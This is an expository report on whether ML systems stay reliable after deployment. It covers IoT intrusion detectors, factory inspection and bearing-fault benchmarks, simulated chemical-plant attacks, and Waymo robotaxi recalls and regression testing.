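A detector's false-alarm rate can rise once it is deployed. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the neural network's rate was 1.0% when the data were split at random and 1.6% on later traffic. On a million flows a day, the difference would add about 6,000 false alarms. Alemayehu and colleagues explain that even if traffic doesn't change, a detector whose threshold just meets a 1% limit on validation data will exceed that limit in use about half the time. With 20,000 independent normal samples, developers can reduce that chance to 5% by allowing 176 false alarms instead of 200.

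Counting every flow separately can make a detector look less useful than it is. If all 100 malicious flows belong to one attack, staff need only one true alert. A stricter threshold might catch only 10% of malicious flows but raise false alarms on only 0.001% of normal ones, producing about 10 true and 10 false alerts a day. If detections were independent, the detector would miss the whole attack less than once in 30,000 times. But a detector that misses one DNS beacon will probably miss the next for the same reason, so a stricter threshold suits noisy attacks better than quiet ones.

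### Altered traffic must still work as an attack

Unlike an image with a few altered pixels, an altered flow record can describe traffic that cannot exist. For example, a flow of 100 packets and 60,000 bytes has an average packet size of 600 bytes. If a test changes only the average, to 900 bytes, no set of packets could produce the new record. The packets also have to follow the network protocol, or the receiving device will reject them. The record also includes the victim's replies, which an attacker can't freely choose.

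The altered traffic must also remain harmful. A flood that slows down until it resembles a video call may escape detection, but it no longer overwhelms the server. A tester who counts this as a successful evasion makes the detector look weaker than it is.

To test robustness, Hakim and colleagues searched for small changes to 100 records that would make each of four models err. Two models lost about 45 percentage points of accuracy and the other two lost 88. But all 16 features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the protocol is TCP, and a record can have only one protocol and one category of port at each end. A small numerical change could make a record partly TCP and partly something else. The paper describes no check that the altered records correspond to real traffic, so the results measure how sensitive the models are to changes in their input numbers, not how easily an attacker could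 evade them.

Hakim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vitorino and others, which also found that realistic changes made detectors for connected devices substantially worse, including those based on decision trees. Limiting attackers to realistic changes therefore does not remove the threat, and it can allow larger changes than a numerical budget does. For instance, an attacker might be able to change a port number completely with almost no drawback, while even a small change in timing could ruin the attack.

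A detector's resistance to altered records is also a poor guide to whether it will catch new kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, an XGBoost model had a worst-case robustness score of 99.8% but detected only 40.2% of attacks of a type missing from its training data.

A safer way to obtain valid test data is to send real packets and let the usual software produce the flow records. Alemayehu and colleagues did this with six kinds of flooding attack against two protocols common in industry. Their attacks did not adapt to the detector, so the test does not cover attackers who try to evade detection.

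### A health monitor that loses its readings

Connected devices can also fail without an intruder. In *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues (2018) describe two ways a component can fail. Its output can have the wrong content, or it can arrive at the wrong time or not at all. A robustness test should include both kinds of failure.

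In an invented example, a wristband measures a patient's blood oxygen every 10 seconds and sends the reading to a bedside hub. The hub sounds an alarm after three low readings in a row, and the test requires an alarm within 60 seconds of a dangerous drop. The developers must also decide how the hub handles a lost reading. It could restart its count or repeat the last value it received. The table gives calculated results for this device, assuming the drop occurs just after a reading.

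| Fault | Lost reading restarts the count | Lost reading repeats the last value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of readings lost at random | Late in 5% of runs | Late in 0.01% of runs |
| 30% of readings lost at random | Late in 35% of runs | Late in 0.8% of runs |
| No connection for five minutes, starting just before the drop | Always late | Always late |
| Sensor stuck at a healthy value | No alarm | No alarm |

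Repeating the last value would do well in a test with only random losses. But if the connection fails, the hub keeps repeating a healthy value even if the patient's condition gets worse. One five-minute failure a day loses only 0.35% of the readings, so the average loss rate is a poor measure of the danger. Repeating values can also cause false alarms, since one faulty low reading followed by two lost ones would count as three low readings.

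An alarm for missing data would catch the connection problem but not the stuck sensor, which keeps sending readings on time. The hub might catch the stuck sensor by checking whether its values vary as a living person's would, or by comparing them with a second sensor's.

These calculations can support a claim that a design handles a particular fault. Showing that the design works in practice would require tests with the patterns of loss and sensor failure that occur in patients' homes. Showing that its risk is acceptable would also require knowing how often dangerous drops occur and how much harm a late alarm causes.

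Medical security research can also test detectors on devices unlike those they are meant to protect. *Anomaly detection in IoT-based healthcare* evaluates models on CICIoT2023, a dataset in which the attacked devices are household products such as cameras, speakers and lamps. Good results on this dataset are weak evidence that the models would detect attacks on a hospital's infusion pumps.

### Memory, delay and energy

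A detector must also fit on the device that runs it. Hakim and colleagues' four models occupy 4.7 to 7.9 KB and need 0.11 to 0.40 milliseconds per record, but these are the same models that failed on other networks. Developers can also shrink a larger neural network by removing some of its connections, although *Input-Layer Starvation* warns that doing this layer by layer can break an intrusion detector.

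Alemayehu and colleagues measured a detector on a Siemens industrial gateway, a small computer that connects a plant's network to the company's other systems. The detector combines a compact neural network with a short decision tree, which gives staff a readable reason for each alert. It uses 31 MB of memory, and each decision takes 2.9 milliseconds and 3.5 millijoules. A million decisions a day would take about 48 minutes of computing and one watt-hour of energy, which is easily manageable.

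Floods are harder to handle because many flows need decisions at once. The gateway takes 2.9 milliseconds per decision, so it can make about 345 a second. If a flood created 5,000 flows a second and each one required a decision, the detector would fall behind during the attack. It could skip some flows, but the developers should then test it with flows skipped.

The time needed for one decision is also only a small part of the time needed to notice an attack. Alemayehu and colleagues divide the detection delay into three parts:

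detection delay = time to export the flow records + time to fill the window + time to compute the answer.

Alemayehu and colleagues' neural network reads 16 records at a time, which take 4 seconds to collect at four flows a second. If the network software exports records every 60 seconds, the interval that Vitorino and colleagues used, the detector could take about 64 seconds to respond. Computing takes only 0.003 seconds of that, so even a faster model would fail a test that requires an alarm within 10 seconds.

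The measurements indicate that the detector fits on the gateway and can keep up with moderate traffic. They do not establish that it would protect a working plant, because the industrial devices in the testbed were software emulations.

Battery-powered sensors have much tighter limits. A coin cell holds roughly 2,400 joules. A detector that used the same 3.5 millijoules per decision and made one decision a second would alone drain the cell in about eight days. Developers would have to run it far less often, make it use much less energy per decision, or move it to the gateway, where it could monitor only the traffic that passes through.

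## Smart manufacturing: do results survive a change of machine, part or lighting?

Conditions in a factory are steadier than on a road or a home network. The camera stays in one place, engineers choose the lamps, and the same kind of part passes thousands of times a day. But lamps age, suppliers change, and mechanics replace worn bearings. Researchers have public data for testing deep learning on three factory tasks: inspecting parts, diagnosing bearings from their vibration, and monitoring a chemical process.

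### Learning from good parts only

Developers of inspection systems rarely have many pictures of defects. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that developers can hardly identify every kind of defect before production starts, while images of good parts are easier to collect and need no manual labelling. Developers therefore often use *anomaly detectors*, which learn what good parts look like and flag anything that deviates.

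One such detector comes from Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*. It works in four steps:

1. A network already trained on other images converts each small square of a good part's image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. The software stores a varied selection of these lists in a *memory bank*.
3. For a new part, it measures how far each square's list is from the nearest stored one.
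4. It flags squares whose distance exceeds a threshold.

The researchers keep an eighth of the good images out of the memory bank and use them to set the threshold. They take the distance that 95% of the squares in these images stay below and multiply it by 1.3 to 1.5. If that distance is 2.0 and the factor is 1.4, the threshold is 2.8. A dimmer lamp could raise the distances all over a good part to 3.0, and the detector would then reject every part. To prevent this, they randomly brighten or darken the training images by up to 20%.

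Testers score these detectors mainly by AUROC and pixel F1. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The pixel F1 applies the F1 score to individual pixels, so it measures how well the detector marks the defect's position. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on a threshold. Suppose a scratch covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 1,200, of which 600 are on the scratch. Half of the marked pixels are correct and 60% of the scratch is found, so the F1 is about 55%. That would probably satisfy an inspector, since the part would still be rejected.

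A detector can also have a high pixel F1 and still miss defective parts, because testers usually pool the pixels of all images. If it marks one 10,000-pixel hole perfectly and misses ten 50-pixel scratches, each on a different part, its F1 is 98%, but ten of the eleven defective parts pass inspection.

### From MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2

The best-known inspection benchmark is MVTec AD, from the machine-vision company MVTec. It has more than 5,000 images in 15 categories of objects and textures. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), leading detectors now exceed an AUROC of 99.9% on it. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the best detectors often differ by less than one percentage point in how well they locate defects. Training the same detector twice can give slightly different results, so gaps that small can't show which design is better.

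Their replacement, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping wall plugs and shiny cans. The training images show parts without defects under regular lighting. One hidden test set uses the same lighting, and another shows the same scenes under a random mix of four to six lighting conditions, so a drop in a detector's score between the two sets must come from the lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers on its server, and entrants to the 2025 challenge could submit only twice a week, which limited how far they could tune a detector to the test.

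The table gives the mean pixel F1 on the two sets. The first four detectors are older designs used as baselines, ISVL won the 2025 challenge, and SuperADD dates from May 2026.

| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| RD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
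| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

MSFlow was the best baseline under regular lighting, but RD scored nearly twice as high as MSFlow under mixed lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow also loses 51.1% on AU-PRO, which measures how well a method locates defects and does not depend on a single threshold, so a poorly placed threshold can't fully explain MSFlow's drop. PatchCore's small fall doesn't show that it is robust, because its score was already very low under regular lighting.

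The newer detectors have closed most of the gap on average, but results still vary widely between products. These are SuperADD's scores. The public test set, whose answers anyone can download, also has varied lighting.

| Product | Public test set | Hidden, regular lighting | Hidden, mixed lighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cans | 0.0% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Wall plugs | 79.2% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Fabric | 93.7% | 88.5% | 86.1% |
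| Walnuts | 75.7% | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Vials | 64.8% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Fruit jelly | 54.7% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Sheet metal | 59.5% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Rice | 73.3% | 73.8% | 74.3% |

Cans and wall plugs account for nearly four fifths of the total fall. Brightening and darkening the training images did not help on cans, perhaps because a new lamp moves the reflections, which is harder to imitate than a change in brightness. ISVL has a lower average but scored 17.0% and 9.2% on cans, so a can maker who chose between the two by average would pick the one that does worse on cans.

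For wall plugs, a change of defects mattered far more than a change of light. The score fell from 79.2% on the public set to 26.4% on the hidden set with regular lighting, which Roming and colleagues attribute to subtler defects in the hidden set. Their detector also tends to overlook missing parts, such as a piece broken off a plug or the contents of a vial, as well as thin scratches and a single hair in the jelly.

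Which detector is more robust can depend on the measure. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of one detector under changed lighting. The first version lost less AUROC than the second (1.7 points against 5.1) but more AU-PRO (9.3 points against 4.3). A factory that only sorts parts would prefer the first version, and one that uses the position of defects to find a faulty machine might prefer the second. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison uses one training run and only 4 to 12 defect-free images per product and lighting condition.

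None of these tests uses a detector built for one product on another. SuperADD uses the same settings for all eight products but builds a separate memory bank for each, so a factory with a new part would have to photograph defect-free examples first. MVTec AD 2 varies only the lighting, so a shifted camera or a blurred lens would need a separate test.

Developers who have pictures of defects can train on them. *Kaputt* (2025), a study of damaged goods in retail logistics, reports an AUROC of up to 94.27% with a large collection of defects, but lower scores with only a few. Even models trained on the large collection struggled with items whose printed design looked like damage, such as a picture of a hole. *ISP-AD* (2026), however, reports that adding even a few real defects to artificial ones in training helped detectors recognise defects with unfamiliar characteristics in industrial images.

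### The same bearing in training and test data

A rolling bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring and balls between them. Damage to any of these makes the machine vibrate in a characteristic way, and a network can learn to identify the damage from the vibration.

Most researchers have tested this on vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Engineers there used electric sparks to cut pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm wide into the rings and balls of undamaged bearings. They fitted each damaged bearing to a test rig and recorded it for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. They used a different bearing for each combination of damage type, size and position, but made all the healthy recordings with a single pair of bearings.

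Researchers usually cut the recordings into short pieces and divide them at random between training and test data. Every bearing then appears in both, so a network can learn to recognise the individual bearing and recall its label. Dividing by load does not solve this, because the same bearings still appear in both sets, at different loads. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine by operating conditions such as load, and one did not explain its method. Nearly all reported scores above 97%.

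A stricter division usually leaves fewer bearings for training, which alone could lower the score. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. They repeated the experiment with data from Paderborn and Ottawa. The table shows the average AUROC for networks that received the vibration as a frequency spectrum.

| Test recordings | Case Western Reserve | Paderborn | Ottawa |
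| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later part of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same bearings, repeat recordings | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| Same bearings, other operating conditions | 99.96% | 92.3% | Not tested |
| Partly the same bearings, with worse damage | Not tested | Not tested | 94.2% |
| Other bearings | 64.3% | 61.3% | 90.2% |

On the Case Western Reserve data, changing the load barely affected the network's performance, but changing the bearing lowered it most of the way to chance level. The 64.3% figure is pessimistic because each network had trained on only one bearing per type of damage. With 12 damaged bearings in training and better settings, the best network reached 74.5%.

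In that fuller test, a random forest (a set of simple decision trees) scored 85.1%, better than the network. It used features that engineers had chosen from their knowledge of bearings. Leaked data can therefore also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Vieira and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data on which no method can exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When the test included bearings from the training data, a model with enough capacity to memorise them scored above this limit and looked better than a simpler model. On new bearings, the simpler model was better as long as the training data included at least four bearings.

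The Ottawa recordings come from 20 bearings, each measured when healthy and at two stages of damage. The network had several examples of each fault to learn from, which probably explains its much better result on new bearings. When the researchers increased the number of different bearings but kept the amount of training data constant, the scores rose. A plant that wants a better detector should therefore record more bearings before recording the same ones for longer.

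Even 90% may be too low for daily use. In the fuller Ottawa test, a network that caught 90% of inner-ring faults raised false alarms on 6.5% of the other recordings. At that rate, staff at a plant with 200 undamaged bearings would have 13 false alarms to investigate after every check. For damage to the cage that holds the balls apart, the false-alarm rate was 46.3%.

The evidence is mixed. The team that published the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy when training and testing on separate bearings, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. The Paderborn team also found that networks trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings that had worn out naturally, which is another reason to be cautious about the artificial pits in the Case Western Reserve data.

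These tests don't show whether the results hold on a different machine, because the training and test recordings came from the same rig each time. Vieira and colleagues consider moving to another rig a harder problem, since the vibration data can differ in many other ways. They advise plants with several machines to keep whole machines out of the training data. A plant can't avoid the problem by training on its own bearing, because it would need recordings of that bearing's failure before the failure happened.

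### Manipulated readings in a simulated chemical plant

Inspection and bearing tests are mostly open-loop, but a chemical plant's control system adjusts the process in response to sensor readings. Researchers often study this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant published in 1993. It turns gases into two liquid products and has 41 sensors and 12 actuators, such as valves. If the reactor's temperature or pressure passes a limit, the plant shuts down. According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), the process is unstable without automatic control, so researchers simulate it with a controller. The simulator has 20 standard faults, including sudden changes, slow drift and sticking valves.

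Many studies use the simulator only to generate data. *Explainability* (2021), for example, reports 96.43% accuracy in detecting the standard faults. This result covers only the model and does not show whether an operator would receive the alarm in time to prevent a shutdown.

In the closed-loop experiment in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a simulated attacker receives every sensor reading and control command, calculates an error and adds it to the readings before they reach the controller. In the example shown, the reactor's pressure then moves into the unsafe range. Few real attackers would have such complete access, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how likely it is.

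A small error can do this. Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller keeps the pressure at 2,700 kPa and the plant has to shut down at 3,000 kPa. If the sensor reads 5% too low, the controller raises the true pressure to about 2,842 kPa before the display shows 2,700. If it reads 10% too low, the true pressure reaches 3,000 kPa. The display shows a normal value the whole time, so a monitor that watches only this sensor would raise no alarm. In an open-loop test, a tester would lower the recorded readings by 10%, but the true pressure in the recording would stay at 2,700 kPa, so the danger would not appear.

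The outcome also depends on whether the shutdown system has its own pressure sensor. If it does, it stops the plant and the company loses production, but if it relies on the false reading, the pressure keeps rising. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) measures lost production. It tests attacks on all the relevant sensors under two control strategies and scores them by plant availability, a system-level measure of the share of time the plant can run.

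### No misses among 300 defective parts

Suppose a manufacturer tests an inspection camera on 300 defective castings and it catches them all. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 are defective, up to one defective part a day could reach customers. To support a limit of one such *escape* in 30 days, the camera would have to catch about 9,000 defective castings without a miss, as many as the line produces in 90 days.

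The rule also assumes 300 independent samples. If the manufacturer photographed 30 castings ten times each, the test gives little more information than 30 single photographs would, and the limit is closer to 10%, or ten escapes a day. Counting those photographs as 300 independent samples is the same mistake as counting many pieces of one bearing's recording as separate tests.

The calculation does not cover new types of defect. If a worn mould starts to produce ten castings a day with a missing corner, and the camera misses them all, ten defective parts escape each day. The result for the 300 cracked castings still holds, but only for defects like those in the sample. SuperADD's trouble with missing pieces shows that a detector can be good at finding one kind of defect and poor at finding another.

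The manufacturer can reduce escapes by lowering the threshold, but the camera will then reject more good parts. Doran (2022) writes in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* that industrial classifiers commonly pass 0.5% to 5% of faulty products, and that companies accept false rejects to avoid this. He gives no data for the range. On the example line, those rates would mean between one escape every two days and five a day. If the camera also rejects 1% of the 9,900 good parts, staff will find about 99 good castings in the reject bin each day, roughly as many as defective ones. If an ageing lamp raises that rate to 5%, they will find 495.

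Only a trial on a working line can measure these rates in actual use, and none of the inspection and bearing studies above reports such a trial. Even *ISP-AD* consists of stored images, although they come from real industrial inspection. A useful trial report would give the trial's duration and the numbers of parts inspected, good parts rejected and defective parts accepted.

The last of these is the hardest to obtain, because someone has to re-inspect the accepted parts. If there is one escape a day among about 9,800 accepted parts, re-inspecting 300 of them each day would find an escape about once a month. A one-week trial with no known escapes is therefore weak evidence, unless staff re-inspect nearly everything or wait for customers' complaints.

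### When a miss can injure someone

A crack in a casting that leads to a complaint when the part is a door handle could injure the driver when the part is in a brake. The manufacturer therefore has to set the acceptable rate of missed defects by what the part is for, even if the camera and the network are identical.

The danger is more direct when a factory relies on a camera to stop a robot arm as a person approaches, a use covered by the Machinery Regulation. Suppose workers enter the robot's area 50 times a day and the camera misses one entry in 1,000. About once every 20 days, the arm would keep moving with someone nearby. That would be unacceptable in any factory, although the same miss rate would be excellent for sorting castings.

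More training data will not necessarily make such a camera safe. *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, a handout from IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, says that some uncertainty remains in any purely data-driven method and that engineers have to reduce it in the design of the whole system, for example by adding sensors. Doran similarly wanted such classifiers to advise rather than decide, and wrote in 2022 that nobody could yet guarantee the functional correctness that a safety certificate requires.

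If a second sensor also misses one entry in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both would miss the same person once in a million entries, or about once in 55 years. But steam or dust could blind two optical sensors at once. If that happened once in 10,000 entries, the arm would fail to stop about once every 200 days. Engineers should therefore test the sensors together under each disturbance, and choose a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a pressure mat on the floor.

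## Do repairs tested on scenarios hold when conditions change?

When a test or an accident reveals a fault, developers repair it, test the repair and return the system to service. Outsiders seldom learn whether the repair lasted. Waymo's robotaxis are an exception because the company must file a recall report for every safety defect, and police, schools and regulators see what the cars do afterwards.

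Waymo can carry out a recall without bringing its robotaxis to a garage. It owns the cars and sends them new software or changes where they may drive, often before it files the report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, covers software that Waymo had begun to replace six months earlier. The table lists five later recalls. The first three rows come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

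| Filed | Cars | Fault | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final repair pending |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
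| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final repair pending |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Ignored a police officer's stop signal once traffic hid the officer | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The first three filings describe the repairs but give no test results, so any explanation of why testing missed a fault is an inference.

### Construction zones on freeways

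Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Jacobs reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that the company had developed new procedures with law enforcement and state safety agencies. There is no public record of which construction-zone tests the cars had passed by then.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next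 day.

Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made a car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. The company started installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

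The failures recurred in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo further limited freeway driving that day, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November.

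On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

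Waymo had tried three times to prevent these failures, in April, in June and on 6 November, and they recurred each time. The June update may have handled closures like the earlier ones but not others. In April the cars missed signs at a ramp and in May they drove between cones, whereas in the autumn some of the closures were marked by patrol cars and construction vehicles. A later software release may have undone part of the repair. Or the repair may have worked most of the time, but failures added up as the cars met more closures, particularly after freeway service reached Austin in September.

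The news accounts of the November filing mention no cases between 25 June and 1 October. That could mean the repair worked at first, or that Waymo started its count in October. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and which software version each car was running.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

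Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November after "successful validation", according to its filing, which does not describe the tests. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

Austin's school district disagreed. In a memo of 20 November, it counted five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had reported that the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. A violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the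 car passed it, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations after the session. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so the session may not have been a full test of the repair.

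Even a test with no violations that day would have been limited evidence. Suppose each car approached a bus every five minutes. Two cars would make 96 approaches in four hours, and 96 approaches without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%. At a 3% rate, a fleet that met 100 stopped buses a week would average three violations a week. A parking lot also lacks many of the conditions that make a real stop difficult, such as several lanes of traffic and other drivers who ignore the bus.

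The best-documented later violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped for the bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American accident investigation board, also notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

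A test of the driving software alone could have counted the stop as a success. To find this failure, testers would have to include the assistant in the system under test, with the image and question the assistant receives and the time available to answer. They would also have to continue the run until the bus retracts its stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The repeated violations show that the repair did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, so incidents had less time to occur than in the almost one year afterwards. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles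 over school bus safety violations*.

### Flooded roads and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The error was in the car's response, so better detection would not have prevented it.

Waymo's first repair was to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood. On the same day, it changed the cars' maps and tightened its weather limits, and by early May it was still developing a permanent solution. Avoiding these roads reduces the risk but does not teach the car to stop. It works only if Waymo knows where and when flooding is likely, so testers would have to check the weather data and maps as well as the driving.

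CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The first limits therefore probably did not cover enough roads or weather conditions. Flooding was still among the recent problems in California that Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed in November, although it gives no details.

On 8 May, a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. The car would have passed a recognition test, since it had recognised the officer's signal. The software update to fix this fault is too recent to show whether it works on the road.

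### What regression testing can catch

A *regression* is a fault in something that an earlier version of the software did correctly. To find regressions, developers keep their old tests and run them again on every new version. A basic procedure has four steps:

1. Store each scenario with its pass/fail rule, and add every failure found on the road.
2. Run the old and new versions on all of them, several times if the results vary.
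3. List the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails.
4. Find the cause of each new failure before release.

The third step matters because a better total can hide new faults. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,920. It may have corrected 50 failures and introduced 30 new ones. If all 30 involve school buses, the update has created a serious problem despite the higher total.

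The school-bus fault was a regression. The cars already had the feature that clears the way for buses, but they drove on too early only after the change to the prediction software. A stored school-bus scenario could have caught this, but only if it reproduced the conditions in which the software classified the car as being in the way and the oracle checked that the car stayed still until the stop arm retracted. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had such a test.

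Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so teaching it to recognise more kinds of traffic cone could also change how it detects cyclists. Developers therefore need a broad set of tests even after a small repair, whereas in conventional software they can often trace which functions depend on a change and rerun only the tests for those. They also need new scenarios, because if they keep adjusting a system until it passes the same stored ones, its results on those tests become a poor guide to how it will perform in other scenarios.

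### When the evidence belongs to an older version

A regression suite can show that a new software version still passes the stored tests, but not that the old version's whole road record applies to it. Suppose a fleet drives five million miles with each of 20 software versions. The first 19 never pass a stopped school bus, and the last does so twice per million miles. The fleet's overall rate is ten violations in 100 million miles, or 0.1 per million, but the current version's rate is 20 times higher.

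Only some updates require the count to start again. The earlier driving record should still apply after an update that changes only the cabin display, but if an update changes how the car predicts other road users, the developer needs new evidence wherever those predictions affect a decision. When an end-to-end network is retrained, ruling out an effect on any part of the driving is much harder.

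Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Waymo released the faulty school-bus software on 20 August and deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first known case came about a week later. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, about 1.6 a week. If one car in 20 had used the new software for the first four weeks, and violations had occurred at the same rate per car, Waymo would have had about a 28% chance of seeing at least one. It could have raised that chance by sending those cars past more school buses.

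### A good average and a recurring failure

Waymo has a reasonable defence. It reported no injuries or collisions in the recent freeway cases, and its own monitoring found the first known school-bus case three days before the first related citation. Quartz (2026) reports that in the spring, Waymo restricted freeway driving and notified regulators before filing a recall. A *Los Angeles Times* analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found that the fleet's crash rate per million miles is falling.

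All of this could be true even if robotaxis had a serious problem at construction zones, because cars spend very little time there. In an example with invented figures, human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles, while robotaxis have 70 outside construction zones. The robotaxis also meet 1,000 closed construction zones, enter 50 of them and injure someone in one.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
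| --- | --- | --- |
| All injury crashes | 400 | 71 |
| Closed construction zones entered, out of 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

The robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers but enter closed construction zones 50 times as often. Even if they encountered 20 times as many closures over the same distance and injured 20 people there, they would still have about 78% fewer injury crashes. The average is the right figure for estimating total harm on the roads, but a construction worker needs to know what happens at closures. California's order is fairly well targeted because it bans driverless cars from freeways but lets them continue on city streets.

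Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 known cases in about six weeks amount to fewer than one in 250,000 trips, but most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane. The relevant rate is the share of encountered closures that the cars entered, which cannot be calculated because the public figures do not include the number encountered.

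Eleven entries without a collision are encouraging but not strong evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. By the formula for a clean record, they are consistent with a collision in up to 24% of entries. The limit would be higher if the three cars that entered together on 5 November counted as one event, because they probably met the same conditions.

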